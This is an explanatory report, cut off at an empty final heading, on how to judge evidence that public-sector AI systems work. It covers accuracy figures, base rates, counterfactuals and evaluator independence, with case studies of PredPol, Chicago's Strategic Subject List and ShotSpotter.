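# Evidence that a public-sector AI system works: testimonials, internal figures and independent evaluation

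## What it means to say that a system works, and what counts as evidence

Police forces, benefit offices, schools and other public bodies use AI systems to pick faces out of a crowd, choose benefit claims to investigate, forecast where crime will happen and draft paperwork. The public body that uses a system is its deployer, and the company that sells it is the vendor. When a regulator asks whether the system works, the deployer usually says yes and offers evidence, such as a detective's story of an arrest, a percentage from the vendor's brochure, a chart of falling crime or a university study. The regulator then has to establish what the deployer means by "works", and whether the evidence would have looked any different if the system did not work.

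### Accuracy, effect and fairness

An accuracy claim is about how often the system's outputs are right. An effect claim is that using the system changes something that matters, such as crime, fraud losses or staff time. A fairness claim is that errors or burdens do not fall more heavily on some groups than others. Officials often treat accuracy as evidence of an effect, since it seems obvious that a tool that predicts well must do some good.

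From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of its predictions and found that it sorted pupils well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, against 70% of the high-risk group. It was much harder to establish whether the warnings helped anyone. The system set its risk groups by dividing a continuous score at fixed cutoffs, so the study could compare pupils just either side of a cutoff, who were nearly alike except for the label. Its best estimate was that a higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise, so the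 system may have helped a good deal or changed nothing.

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) starts from the premise that a forecast of bad grades helps a pupil only if somebody responds to it, with tutoring or money for example. Wisconsin recommended that schools look at high-risk pupils first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it never prescribed what schools should do with the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did. Perdomo and colleagues think thin guidance may be part of the explanation. They also argue that the state could have chosen an equally suitable group of pupils from facts about schools and districts alone, without scoring individual pupils.

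The fairness of the same system is also hard to judge. Its predictions were more accurate for non-White pupils than for White ones, but the researchers concluded that this gap could still have moved White pupils ahead of equally at-risk classmates in the queue for help. A deployer that claims fairness therefore has to specify both the groups and the benefit or burden it means before anyone can test the claim.

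The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, distinguishes technical tests of an AI system from studies of its impact, and acknowledges that few impact studies had been done.

### What an accuracy figure can hide

Accuracy figures can mislead when the thing being sought is rare. In an invented example, a police force points a facial recognition camera at a shopping street and loads the software with a watchlist, the set of face images it compares with passers-by. In one day 60,000 people walk past, of whom 20 are on the watchlist. The software flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 in every 6,000 of everyone else.

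Of 60,000 passers-by, 20 are on the watchlist. The system correctly flags 18 of them and misses 2. It also wrongly flags about 10 of the other 59,980, so more than a third of the roughly 28 people officers stop are the wrong people. Yet the vendor can truthfully advertise a true positive identification rate (the share of passes by people on the watchlist that the system correctly flags) of 90% and a false positive identification rate (the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that it wrongly flags) of under 0.02%.

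Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, here 18 out of 28, or 64%. It depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among the people checked, here 20 in 60,000 or 1 in 3,000. With *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If 200 people in the same crowd are on the watchlist, the same software produces 180 correct alerts and still about 10 false ones, a precision of 95%. If only 10 are on the watchlist, precision falls to 47%. Precision depends on how many watchlisted people are in the crowd as well as on the software, so a figure from one street on one day does not apply to another.

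The operator controls the third quantity. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the force raises that threshold, so that the software wrongly flags only 1 in 30,000 people but catches only 60% of those on the watchlist. Officers now see 12 correct alerts and 2 false ones. Precision rises to 86%, but the software misses 8 wanted people instead of 2. A vendor could quote the 90% detection rate from the lower threshold and the 1 in 30,000 false alert rate from the higher one. Both figures would be accurate, but the software does not achieve them at the same threshold.

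Overall accuracy is misleading here. At the original setting, the software classifies 59,988 of 60,000 people correctly, or 99.98%. A system that never raised an alert would classify 59,980 correctly, or 99.97%.

The force cannot compute all of these numbers from its own logs, either. If officers establish who each flagged person really was, they can work out precision. They cannot work out the 90%, because nobody knows which wanted people passed unflagged. For that a tester has to know in advance who is in the crowd. One way is a technology evaluation, which runs the software on recorded data away from live use. Another is a field test, in the place and conditions of real use, with volunteers whose faces are on the list. (The Metropolitan Police's live trials in London supply real figures of this sort.)

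Totals can also hide a fairness problem. If 8 of the 10 false alerts fall on a group that makes up a quarter of the crowd, its members face about twelve times the risk of a wrongful stop that everyone else does, yet the headline rate is the same as if the false alerts were spread evenly.

### What would have happened anyway

A claim that a system had an effect depends on what would have happened without it, which no agency's records contain. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, calls this by its standard term, the counterfactual. Evaluators usually estimate it from a comparison group of similar people, places or periods without the system.

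Without a comparison group, even accurate before-and-after figures can mislead, because of regression to the mean. If you roll sixty dice and then reroll only the sixes, the average of those dice drops from 6 to about 3.5, though the dice haven't changed. Agencies tend to introduce new systems where last year's figures were worst. Some of those places have lasting problems and others just had a bad year, so their average would probably have improved without the system.

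A randomised controlled trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the system. The two groups are then alike on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure, so evaluators can attribute a later difference between them to the system. This method suits software better than most public programmes because an agency can switch access on and off. The UK Government guidance suggests randomising who gets a tool, when they get it, or who receives encouragement to use it. Where an agency has already rolled a tool out to everyone, evaluators fall back on designs like the Wisconsin comparison around a cut-off, or compare trends in places that did and did not adopt the system.

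Chance can still affect the result. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when one at least that large would rarely occur if the system had no effect, usually less than one time in twenty. The Wisconsin estimate was not statistically significant, because its range included zero. Such a result is weak evidence of no effect unless the study had enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. HM Treasury warns that small studies can miss real effects and show ones that do not exist. Small samples also make accuracy figures uncertain. If a camera flags 18 of 20 volunteers, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

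A study can miss a real effect because it is too small. An experiment in Kansas City, published in 1974, varied police patrol across 15 beats, and its well-publicised conclusion was that the amount of patrol made no difference to crime. Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, point out that robbery had differed substantially with patrol, but that 15 beats were too few for the difference to reach significance. By their account, the result misled the field for almost two decades, until a trial at 110 high-crime locations, in which Sherman took part, reached the opposite conclusion. A regulator who reads "no significant effect" should ask how big an effect the study could have found. The same question matters just as much when a deployer reports "no significant difference" in error rates between ethnic groups, because a small test is less likely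 to detect a difference, which favours the deployer.

### Kinds of evidence, from praise to trials

The weakest evidence in common use is the testimonial, a user's or buyer's statement that the system helps, without a measurement others can check. Testimonials can show that staff use the tool, what they use it for and what annoys them about it. But the officer in the invented street will remember the 18 good stops and cannot remember the 2 people who slipped past. The person who praises a system is also often the person who chose to buy it.

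An internal metric is a figure that the deployer or vendor computes from its own records. It is cheap to produce and up to date, and it may cover every case rather than a sample. But the figure depends heavily on what the agency counts. If officers record an alert as correct whenever they find some reason to make an arrest, measured precision rises even though the software has not changed. Internal metrics are weakest as evidence of effects. According to HM Treasury, an agency that monitors benefits can learn whether an expected improvement has arrived, but it needs an evaluation to learn whether the system caused it.

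A vendor test is typically a technology evaluation. It can show what the software can do in good conditions, and whether this year's version beats last year's on the same images. But vendors often set these tests themselves. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, describing the standard practice at a Stanford workshop as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A vendor that picks the images and the threshold can get a high score without cheating. Whether it may then advertise that score is a matter of consumer law.

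Most things look better when tested under good conditions. The 2018 review *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion* compared demonstration studies, done under ideal, tightly controlled conditions, with evaluations of routine use. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations (a standard deviation being the usual spread of the outcome among pupils) in 16 demonstration studies and 0.13 in 18 routine ones. These were school programmes, so the ratio does not carry over to software, but the gap is a reason to give less weight to results from controlled demonstrations of an AI system.

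In a commissioned evaluation, the deployer or vendor pays outsiders to do the study and supplies the data. The agency gets skills it may lack, and the outsiders get records they could not otherwise see. The client can still shape the result through the choice of question, for example by asking whether staff like the tool instead of whether it changes anything. In an independent evaluation, the deployer and vendor do not control the design, data access or publication. This avoids that problem, but the evaluators sometimes have worse access and understand less about how the agency works.

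A controlled trial is a way of designing a study, whereas the other labels on this list, which people often rank below it, mostly describe who produced the evidence. A vendor can run a randomised trial of its own product, and an independent professor can publish a weak before-and-after chart. HM Treasury notes that the strict protocol a trial needs can make its results harder to apply elsewhere, and that the control group can't always be kept unaffected. A trial of whether cameras reduce robbery also won't produce a false alert rate for each ethnic group unless somebody designs it to.

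*Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, a 2021 review, found that evaluations reported significantly larger benefits when the programme's own developer was involved. The review leaves open whether this was bias or whether developers made sure that staff delivered the programme properly. Sherman and Strang add that outsiders can be biased towards failure, because a negative finding about a popular programme attracts attention. Their example is a set of 12 trials of restorative justice, in which offenders meet the people they harmed. The 8 trials that independent evaluators analysed found more benefit than the 4 that the developers analysed. Sherman and Strang were those developers, so they are not disinterested, although this result is the opposite of what people usually suspect of developers. The 2025 update of the exclusion review, *School‐Based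 Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion. An Updated Systematic Review*, found that many randomised trials are hard to vouch for as well. Its reviewers checked each trial against eight possible sources of bias, and on six of them they rated more than half the trials as high risk or unclear, often because the trial reports gave too little detail to judge.

The ranking is best treated as a starting presumption, then, which the details of a particular study can overturn.

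### Four questions about independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and findings, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. For a public-sector system, a reader can mostly judge this by asking who paid, who designed the study, who held the data, and who could stop publication.

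Funding threatens an evaluator's independence most when the funder can take it back. Adan and colleagues treat a grant that the funder cannot withdraw at will as the evaluator's own resource, but credits from a technology provider as only partly the evaluator's own. The hope of another contract can have a similar influence. Sherman and Strang argue that evaluators should disclose past funding from government agencies just as they disclose funding from companies, because an agency can want a favourable result as much as any firm.

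An evaluation's design includes its outcome, period, threshold and comparison group, and a small change to any of these can reverse the conclusion. In the British trials of restorative justice, the independent evaluator had measured whether offenders were reconvicted at all. Sherman saw a draft and suggested counting how often they were reconvicted. The evaluator added that analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions across seven trials. The combined result was statistically significant, although no single trial's result was. The suggestion was reasonable and the evaluator was free to refuse it, but it is still worth knowing that it came from the programme's side.

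Control of data is the hardest condition to meet, because the deployer nearly always has the records. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the resources it ran on never achieved more than partial independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outsiders working inside AI companies, warns that a company can undermine an assessment or its credibility by controlling the assessors' access, notes or records too tightly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that regulators accept "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that nobody can pass by withholding information.

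When an agency can stop publication, the public can be misled even by the studies it releases. If it commissions five evaluations and releases only the two it likes, both may be sound and the public will still have the wrong picture. UK government researchers work under a protocol that presumes they will publish everything, within 12 weeks of agreeing the final output. HM Treasury also advises evaluators to get ministers' offices to agree publication plans at the outset, so that nobody suspects the findings influenced the decision about whether to publish.

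Most evaluations are independent in some respects but not in others. A deployer may pay for a study and hold the data but have no say over the study's design or release. A regulator could reasonably trust that study more than one by a self-funded team that had to accept whatever data the deployer sent.

### Why agencies use their own figures

An agency can have decent reasons to rely on figures it collects itself. A trial big enough to detect a modest effect may need dozens of sites, which a police force with one camera van does not have. HM Treasury asks for evaluation in proportion to the stakes, and accepts light-touch monitoring for a low-risk measure that already has good evidence behind it. Many AI systems will not qualify, because according to UK Government guidance their novelty is likely to call for more evaluation than ordinary projects of similar size. Vendors also update software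 often, so a two-year study may end up assessing a version that is no longer in use. The same guidance addresses this with several rounds of evaluation as a system develops.

Some records are also sensitive. Watchlists contain personal data, and a benefit office that publishes exactly how it selects claims for checking would help the people it is trying to catch. Staff knowledge matters too. Case workers know that a particular closing code means "claimant moved away" and not "no fraud found", and an outsider who doesn't know this will get the wrong answer even if their statistical methods are excellent.

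These are good reasons to manage a system day to day on internal metrics. They are weaker reasons to present those metrics to the public as proof of an effect, and they do not excuse an agency for failing to record conditions before it introduced the system. Under the UK Government guidance, agencies should document precisely, before launch, how staff do the work without AI. An agency can do this cheaply and in private, but will struggle to reconstruct the information later.

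## Predictive policing in Los Angeles, Plainfield, Shreveport and Chicago

Predictive policing means using statistics to choose places or people for police attention before a crime happens. The best-known product for choosing places, PredPol, grew out of work by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and shut down at the end of 2023. By then, customers had praised the product, its founders had tested it in a randomised trial, and journalists had reported that its predictions were almost never correct.

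### How the software chose its boxes

PredPol divided a city into squares about 150 metres (500 feet) on a side and ranked them by the chance of a crime there during the next shift. Commanders gave officers a map with the top-ranked squares marked. Officers were supposed to patrol these squares visibly when they had time between calls, to deter crimes such as car break-ins. The software used the type, place and time of past crime reports and held no information about individuals.

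The model came from seismology. An earthquake raises the risk of another nearby for a while, and a burglary seems to do the same for the houses around it. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the rate of crime in a box at time *t* as:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the box's background rate, which the software estimated from the previous 365 days of reports. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times *t*ᵢ. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly the added risk fades. In an invented example, a box has a background rate of one burglary every 50 days, so μ is 0.02 a day, and θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary today raises the rate to 0.03, and the extra 0.01 halves about every week.

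Nobody knows which burglaries are aftershocks, so the software started with a guess at the three quantities and used it to calculate how likely each past crime was to be an aftershock. It then re-estimated the quantities from those probabilities and repeated the two steps until the estimates stabilized.

In practice, the model's predictions seem to have depended heavily on the background rate. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the model's boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there 30 days later. For the human analyst's boxes, the figures were 27% and 3%. Police have long used hot spot policing, which means sending patrols to places with persistent crime, and there is good evidence that it works. In a company document that Vice's *Dozens of Cities Have Secretly Experimented With Predictive Policing Software* made public, the co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham described PredPol as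 "just a much more refined approach to hot spot policing". A buyer therefore needs to know how much PredPol improves on ordinary hot spot policing.

### What the company told buyers

PredPol was already selling its software in 2012, while the Los Angeles trial was still running. Techdirt described the sales pitch in *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013), drawing on an SF Weekly investigation. On a web page titled "Proven Results", the company credited the software with a 13% fall in crime in the LAPD's Foothill Division. The chart showed a fall of about one crime a day, and its data stopped in May 2012. Techdirt found in later figures that burglaries in Foothill had fallen from 668 in 2011 to 494 in 2012, then risen to 544 in 2013. Car thefts went from 712 to 634 and back to 700.

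Police Magazine's *PredPol Rolls Out Crime Prediction Technology* (2013) reported that burglaries and car thefts fell by 12% to 25% in Los Angeles and Santa Cruz after the cities began using the software. By Techdirt's count, crimes in Santa Cruz rose by 20% in 2012, from 580 to 697. The two reports cover different crimes and periods, so both may be right. None of these figures has a comparison group, and a police force can usually get a favorable figure by choosing a different start date.

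Atlanta's evidence is better on this point. Its police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013, and according to R Street, a free-market think tank that has reviewed the research on policing, crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones while rising in the others. Two zones is still a very small sample, and a force that chooses its own pilot zones may pick ones where crime was about to fall anyway.

The accuracy claims had a similar weakness. One PredPol salesman's emails to the San Francisco police ended with the claim that its predictions were "twice as accurate" as those of veteran officers. Upturn, a US group that studies technology and justice, surveyed the vendors' marketing in *Predictive Policing Systems* and found that such claims rarely gave a baseline. One vendor promised to predict more than twice as much crime in every city it had looked at, without saying what it was comparing its predictions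 with.

Some of the praise was a condition of sale. The city of Alhambra, near Los Angeles, bought the software for $27,500 in 2012 under a contract that required its officials to "provide testimonials, as requested by PredPol". They also had to introduce the company to other agencies, host visitors, and take part in joint press conferences and trade shows. The clauses that Techdirt reproduced include no discount for Alhambra in return. Los Angeles, the company's showcase customer, was paying nothing for the software when its inspector general looked into the matter in 2019. A testimonial required by contract is nearly worthless as evidence, because the customer has to supply it whether or not the software helps.

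PredPol also tried to influence a test in which the New York police were comparing vendors' software. In an email published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the company told the police that "the current test will not yield correct predictive accuracy results". It asked for a phone call about changing the parameters. The complaint may have been fair, since a badly designed test can make a good product look bad. But if a deployer settles the test conditions privately with one vendor, nobody else can judge the result.

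### The 2015 trial

Mohler and six colleagues ran the study that PredPol's marketing called its randomised controlled trials, in three LAPD divisions and two police districts in Kent, England, between 2011 and 2013. Two of the seven had founded PredPol, three more held stock in it, and the other two worked for the LAPD and Kent Police. The paper discloses the shareholdings. The study had some independent funding from US government research grants, but PredPol and the police forces controlled the design, data and analysis.

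The researchers first tested whether the software chose better boxes than a trained analyst. The software and the analyst each placed 20 boxes per 12-hour shift, and the researchers counted the share of reported crimes that fell inside them. They scored only boxes that officers had not received, so that patrols could not affect the count. For comparison, they also calculated the shares that a simple map of the previous seven days' crimes and randomly placed boxes would have caught.

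| Area | Model | Analyst | Seven-day map | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The model predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, which supports the claim of "twice as accurate" in Los Angeles but a smaller advantage in Kent. The Kent results are statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, gaps at least that large would occur by luck about 6% of the time in Maidstone and 8% in Sevenoaks.

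The analysts did no better than the seven-day map, so they were a fairly weak benchmark. The trial did not include a plain ranking of boxes by the past year's crimes, which would have been a stronger benchmark because the model's boxes barely moved from week to week.

The second question was whether crime fell. On 510 days across the three Los Angeles divisions, the software and the analyst each prepared a map, and a random number decided which one officers got. The two kinds of map looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew which they had. The design is strong because the same officers patrolled the same neighbourhoods under both conditions.

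The paper's headline 7.4% reduction in crime is measured against an estimate of crime with no patrol time in boxes, not against the days when officers used the analyst's map. The researchers fitted lines relating each day's crime to the number of minutes officers spent in boxes. On the software's days, the line sloped down by about one crime per 1,000 minutes. At the average amount of patrol, that means 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, which is 7.4% of the 58.17 a week that the fitted lines give for no time in boxes.

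The comparison is therefore between patrolling the boxes and not patrolling them, and patrol time was not randomly assigned. Officers went to the boxes when they had spare time. They had less of it on busy days, which may also have more burglaries, so more patrol time could coincide with less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody.

This problem affects both kinds of day alike, so the software's advantage should appear as the difference between the two slopes. The slope was statistically significant on the software's days but not on the analyst's, when it was about half as steep. That does not make the difference between the slopes significant. Based on the paper's published estimates and margins of error, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than four times in ten.

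In the published counts, victims and police reported 1,938 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars on the 249 days when officers used the software's map, and 2,065 on the 261 days when they used the analyst's. After adjusting for how many days each map was used in each division, crime was about 1% lower on the software's days. Given the random variation in counts this size, the plausible range is roughly 7% lower to 5% higher. That range includes both the gap of around 4% implied by the trial's own model and no gap at all. Mohler and colleagues had good evidence for the accuracy claim but little evidence that the software cut crime more than analysts did.

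CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates the method "Promising" based on this one trial. Its summary describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols, which the paper does not show. The paper also projects savings of $17.3 million a year if the whole LAPD adopted the system, again compared with no patrols in the boxes. The paper's projection for analysts' maps is $8.2 million, so by its own figures about half of the saving would come without the software.

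### Routine use in Los Angeles

By 2019 the LAPD had used PredPol for eight years, and the city's police commission asked its inspector general to review it. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) began with figures from the department's own dashboard. According to the dashboard, officers spent 28,264 hours in PredPol boxes in 2018, 41% more than the year before, and vehicle crime fell by 3%.

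The inspector general then compared those hours with PredPol's own records, which came from GPS devices in the cars, and the two did not match. In the Devonshire area, the dashboard showed 3,877 hours and PredPol showed 901. In Harbor, the dashboard showed 9 and PredPol showed 373. Officers had to enter one code when they arrived and another when they left, so forgetting a code could add hours to the dashboard or leave them out. The GPS records were also flawed, as the most visited box in the city, with 458 visits in one month, contained a police building. Because of these problems, the inspector general dropped the planned analysis and concluded that the data made it difficult to judge whether PredPol reduced crime.

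GPS records for January 2019 show that officers made 24,247 visits to the boxes, and 74% of them lasted less than a minute, which suggests that most were cars driving past. The visits totalled 1,293 hours, or about two hours a day for each of the LAPD's 21 areas. In the trial, officers had logged around ten hours a day per division, with an average stop of 20 minutes. Some of the drop may come from better measurement, because the trial relied on officers logging in and out, which the inspector general warned can overstate time. If the drop was real, the relationship the trial found between patrol time and crime implies that two hours a day would prevent less than one crime a week per area, an effect too small to detect in citywide crime figures.

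The inspector general recommended that the department look for independent evaluations of the software. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reported that Jamie Garcia of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group that had pressed for the review, was disappointed that the review left out the effect of these programmes on the people they targeted. The LAPD stopped using PredPol in 2020.

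### Counting hits in Plainfield

The largest outside study of the software is *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), by The Markup, a US news organisation. Its reporters followed a link on the LAPD's website to an unprotected server and found millions of predictions that the company had made for police departments across the country. They analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 agencies over nearly three years, and found that the predicted crime locations fell disproportionately in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents than the surrounding city.

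The company's founders had already made a fairness claim, reporting that in the Los Angeles trial people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether officers used the software's map or the analyst's. Both findings can be true, because the founders compared the software with existing police practice and The Markup compared it with where people live. A system that is no worse than the analysts will still concentrate police in poor neighbourhoods if the analysts did.

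Accuracy was harder to check. PredPol's predictions were supposed to prevent crimes by attracting patrols, so if an officer visited a box and nothing happened there, the prediction may have been wrong or the officer may have deterred a crime. The reporters could count hits fairly only in boxes that no officer had visited, and they needed patrol records to identify those boxes. Most of the 38 departments said they had no such records or that they were not public. One supplied records for a day or two, and only Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough.

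Officers in Plainfield had visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes, so few that the records at first looked broken. Late in the reporting, city officials explained that the police had paid for the software and fed it data but had rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, and that the visits were coincidences. This disuse made Plainfield a good place to test the software.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported results for the remaining 23,631 predictions, made between February and December 2018. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the box during the shift, which lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, or under 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software grouped together (32 of 5,722 predictions), and 0.1% for burglary.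 Adding the visited boxes back made no significant difference.

The reporters were generous in counting hits. They enlarged each box to 600 feet a side to allow for imprecise addresses and checked the locations of hundreds of crimes by hand. The true hit rate was probably higher, because they could count only reported crimes and many victims never call the police.

The Geolitica website also carried a testimonial from Sergeant Larry Brown of the Plainfield police, who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location and added, "I train our 100+ officers on how to patrol PredPol boxes". His former colleague Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he did not know of the incident and did not believe the department had used the software often, "if at all". The reporters could not reach Brown, who retired in 2018. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the second.

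The Markup sent Geolitica its findings and method before publication, but Geolitica did not respond to them. SoundThinking, the gunshot detection company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and was buying some of its technology, but told the reporters that it had not bought the crime prediction code. The closest thing to a defence is a warning reported in a thesis by Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, another former customer. When her department complained, Geolitica said that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

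### What chance would have scored

The 0.6% rate is low, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how other methods would have scored. It measures precision, and the software issued 80 predictions a day in Plainfield for types of crime that people reported about once a day. Even if it had covered all 336 of those crimes with one box each, only 1.4% of its predictions would have been right, or perhaps twice that where overlapping shifts let two boxes catch the same crime.

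The Markup's data can be used to make a rough estimate of how often random boxes would have matched a crime. The software flagged about 360 different places during the 297 days of the study. One shift is about 1/634 of that period, so there were around 228,000 combinations of place and shift. Victims reported 139 robberies and aggravated assaults. If all of them happened in those 360 places, a random box would have matched one about 0.06% of the time, or 0.09% allowing for overlap between the enlarged boxes. Over 5,722 predictions, chance would have produced three to five matches. The software produced 32, covering 20 separate crimes, which is roughly six to nine times as many matches as expected by chance.

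For burglary, the same calculation gives five to seven matches by chance, compared with about eight actual matches. The Markup described the software as slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". On these estimates, that description is fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

The company's own trial looks similar when scored by hit rate. In the Southwest Division test, where the model beat the analyst by more than two to one, 46 crimes fell inside the model's roughly 4,680 boxes, a hit rate of 1% in a busier district than Plainfield. The analyst's hit rate was a little over 0.4%. PredPol's claim of "twice as accurate" and The Markup's figure of "less than 1%" are both correct, and they could describe the same software performing equally well.

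Beating chance is an easy standard, however, since crime clusters and any officer knows some of the places where it does. The useful comparison would be with boxes chosen by a Plainfield analyst, but nobody chose any. If the software had kept its trial advantage of 1.4 to 2.2 times there, an analyst would have scored between 0.25% and 0.4% for robbery and assault. This is only a guess, because the ratio comes from a study by the company's founders of burglaries and car crime in Los Angeles and Kent. Lalley wrote that many of her officers thought their own experience led them to predictions much like the software's.

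Low precision is also a problem whatever the software is compared with. An officer would have had to visit about 180 of the predicted robbery and assault boxes to be present for one match. At 20 minutes a visit, that would have taken 60 hours. The patrols might deter other crimes, but they also expose residents to more police stops. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed an early paper by the founders and approved of its modelling, told The Markup that sending police to places where crimes don't occur can do harm.

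### Shreveport, and what a null result can show

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model for forecasting property crime. The US National Institute of Justice supported an experiment with the model and used RAND, a non-profit research organisation with no stake in the software, to evaluate it. According to R Street, this was one of the earliest controlled trials of software that forecasts where crime will happen. Property crime did not fall appreciably more in the areas with the model than in similar areas without it.

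This was a different model from PredPol, and the result has several possible explanations. The predictions may have been poor. They may have been good, but officers did little that they would not have done anyway, as seems to have happened in Los Angeles, where most visits to boxes lasted no more than a minute. Or the programme may have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect.

Trials that compare areas of a single city are especially prone to the last problem because they have so few areas to compare. If three areas used the software and three did not, and crime in each drifted up or down by about 10% a year for reasons unrelated to the software, chance alone would typically separate the two groups by about 8%. A 10% drift is modest, given that burglaries in Foothill fell by a quarter in one year and rose by a tenth the next. If the software really cut crime by 7.4%, such a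 trial would produce a statistically significant result at most one time in seven, and a regulator would most likely read that the system had no effect.

Even such a weak trial is informative about large effects. If those two groups ended up with similar crime levels, it would be hard to believe that the software cut crime by 25%, the upper end of what Police Magazine reported in 2013. The software could still have cut crime by 5% or 10%, or increased it by as much. If evaluators publish the whole range of plausible effects, readers can see which claims are still consistent with the results.

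A null result does not help the deployer's case. A police force that says its software reduces crime needs a trial that can show it, and few such trials exist. R Street cites a 2024 review of place-based prediction that screened 161 studies and found only six that met its strongest standard, which required randomisation, testing in the field and a check on whether crime had moved elsewhere.

### Chicago's list of people

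The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, launched in 2012, eventually scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern* counted almost 400,000 people in the data the city released on the list. Almost 290,000 of them, about one Chicagoan in ten, had scores that the police said would bring extra scrutiny. Upturn also found that age was the biggest factor in a person's score.

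So many people scored above the threshold, and shootings were so rare, that the great majority of those flagged would never be involved in one. Police visited and warned one of them, Robert McDaniel, because of his score, although he had only a short criminal record.

RAND researchers evaluated the first version, a 2013 pilot. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes it as a programme in which the police referred the people at highest estimated risk of gun violence to local officers. People were not placed on the list at random, so the evaluators had to construct a comparison group. According to R Street, they found that the list did not reduce gun violence, and that the people on it were no less likely to be shot but more likely to be arrested.

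The evaluators might have expected people on the list to do somewhat worse than a comparison group, because the police had chosen them for being at high risk and statistical matching cannot capture all of that risk. This could explain some of the extra arrests. Officers could also have produced the same pattern by using a list meant for prevention as a list of suspects. Under either explanation, the extra arrests are not evidence that the programme protected anybody.

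Chicago's inspector general examined how the police had run the system, which RAND's outcome figures did not measure. The office criticised unreliable scores, inadequate staff training and weak controls on who could see the data. It also objected that the programme attached consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction. The city retired the list in 2019.

Other cities have had better results from identifying the people most at risk and using focused deterrence, in which police warn them directly while also offering social services and community support. R Street cites a review of two dozen evaluations in which most such programmes clearly reduced violence. Chicago's failure is therefore much stronger evidence against the way the city used its list than against the idea that a small number of people account for much of a city's violence.

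## ShotSpotter and Evolv: what vendors' accuracy figures measured

Chicago was also the largest customer for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police. The vendor, now called SoundThinking, advertises 97% accuracy. Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that about 9% of alerts led police to evidence of a gun crime, and New York City's auditors found in 2024 that officers had confirmed about 13% of one month's alerts as shootings. All three figures come from real records, but they differ because each calculation used a different definition of a correct alert.

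### How ShotSpotter locates a gunshot

ShotSpotter locates gunfire with microphones spread across a neighbourhood. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone 170 metres further from the gun than another picks up the shot half a second later. That delay places the gun somewhere on a curve. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the gun should be where the two cross. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the system also uses the angle at which the sound arrives.

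ShotSpotter's software discards most noises. A company employee then listens to what remains, looks at the waveform and decides whether to alert the police, ideally within 60 seconds. According to the confidential reviewer manual, which the news agency AP obtained, reviewers should consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". The company says human review makes alerts more accurate. Any accuracy figure therefore describes the software and the reviewers together.

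### What the 97% counts

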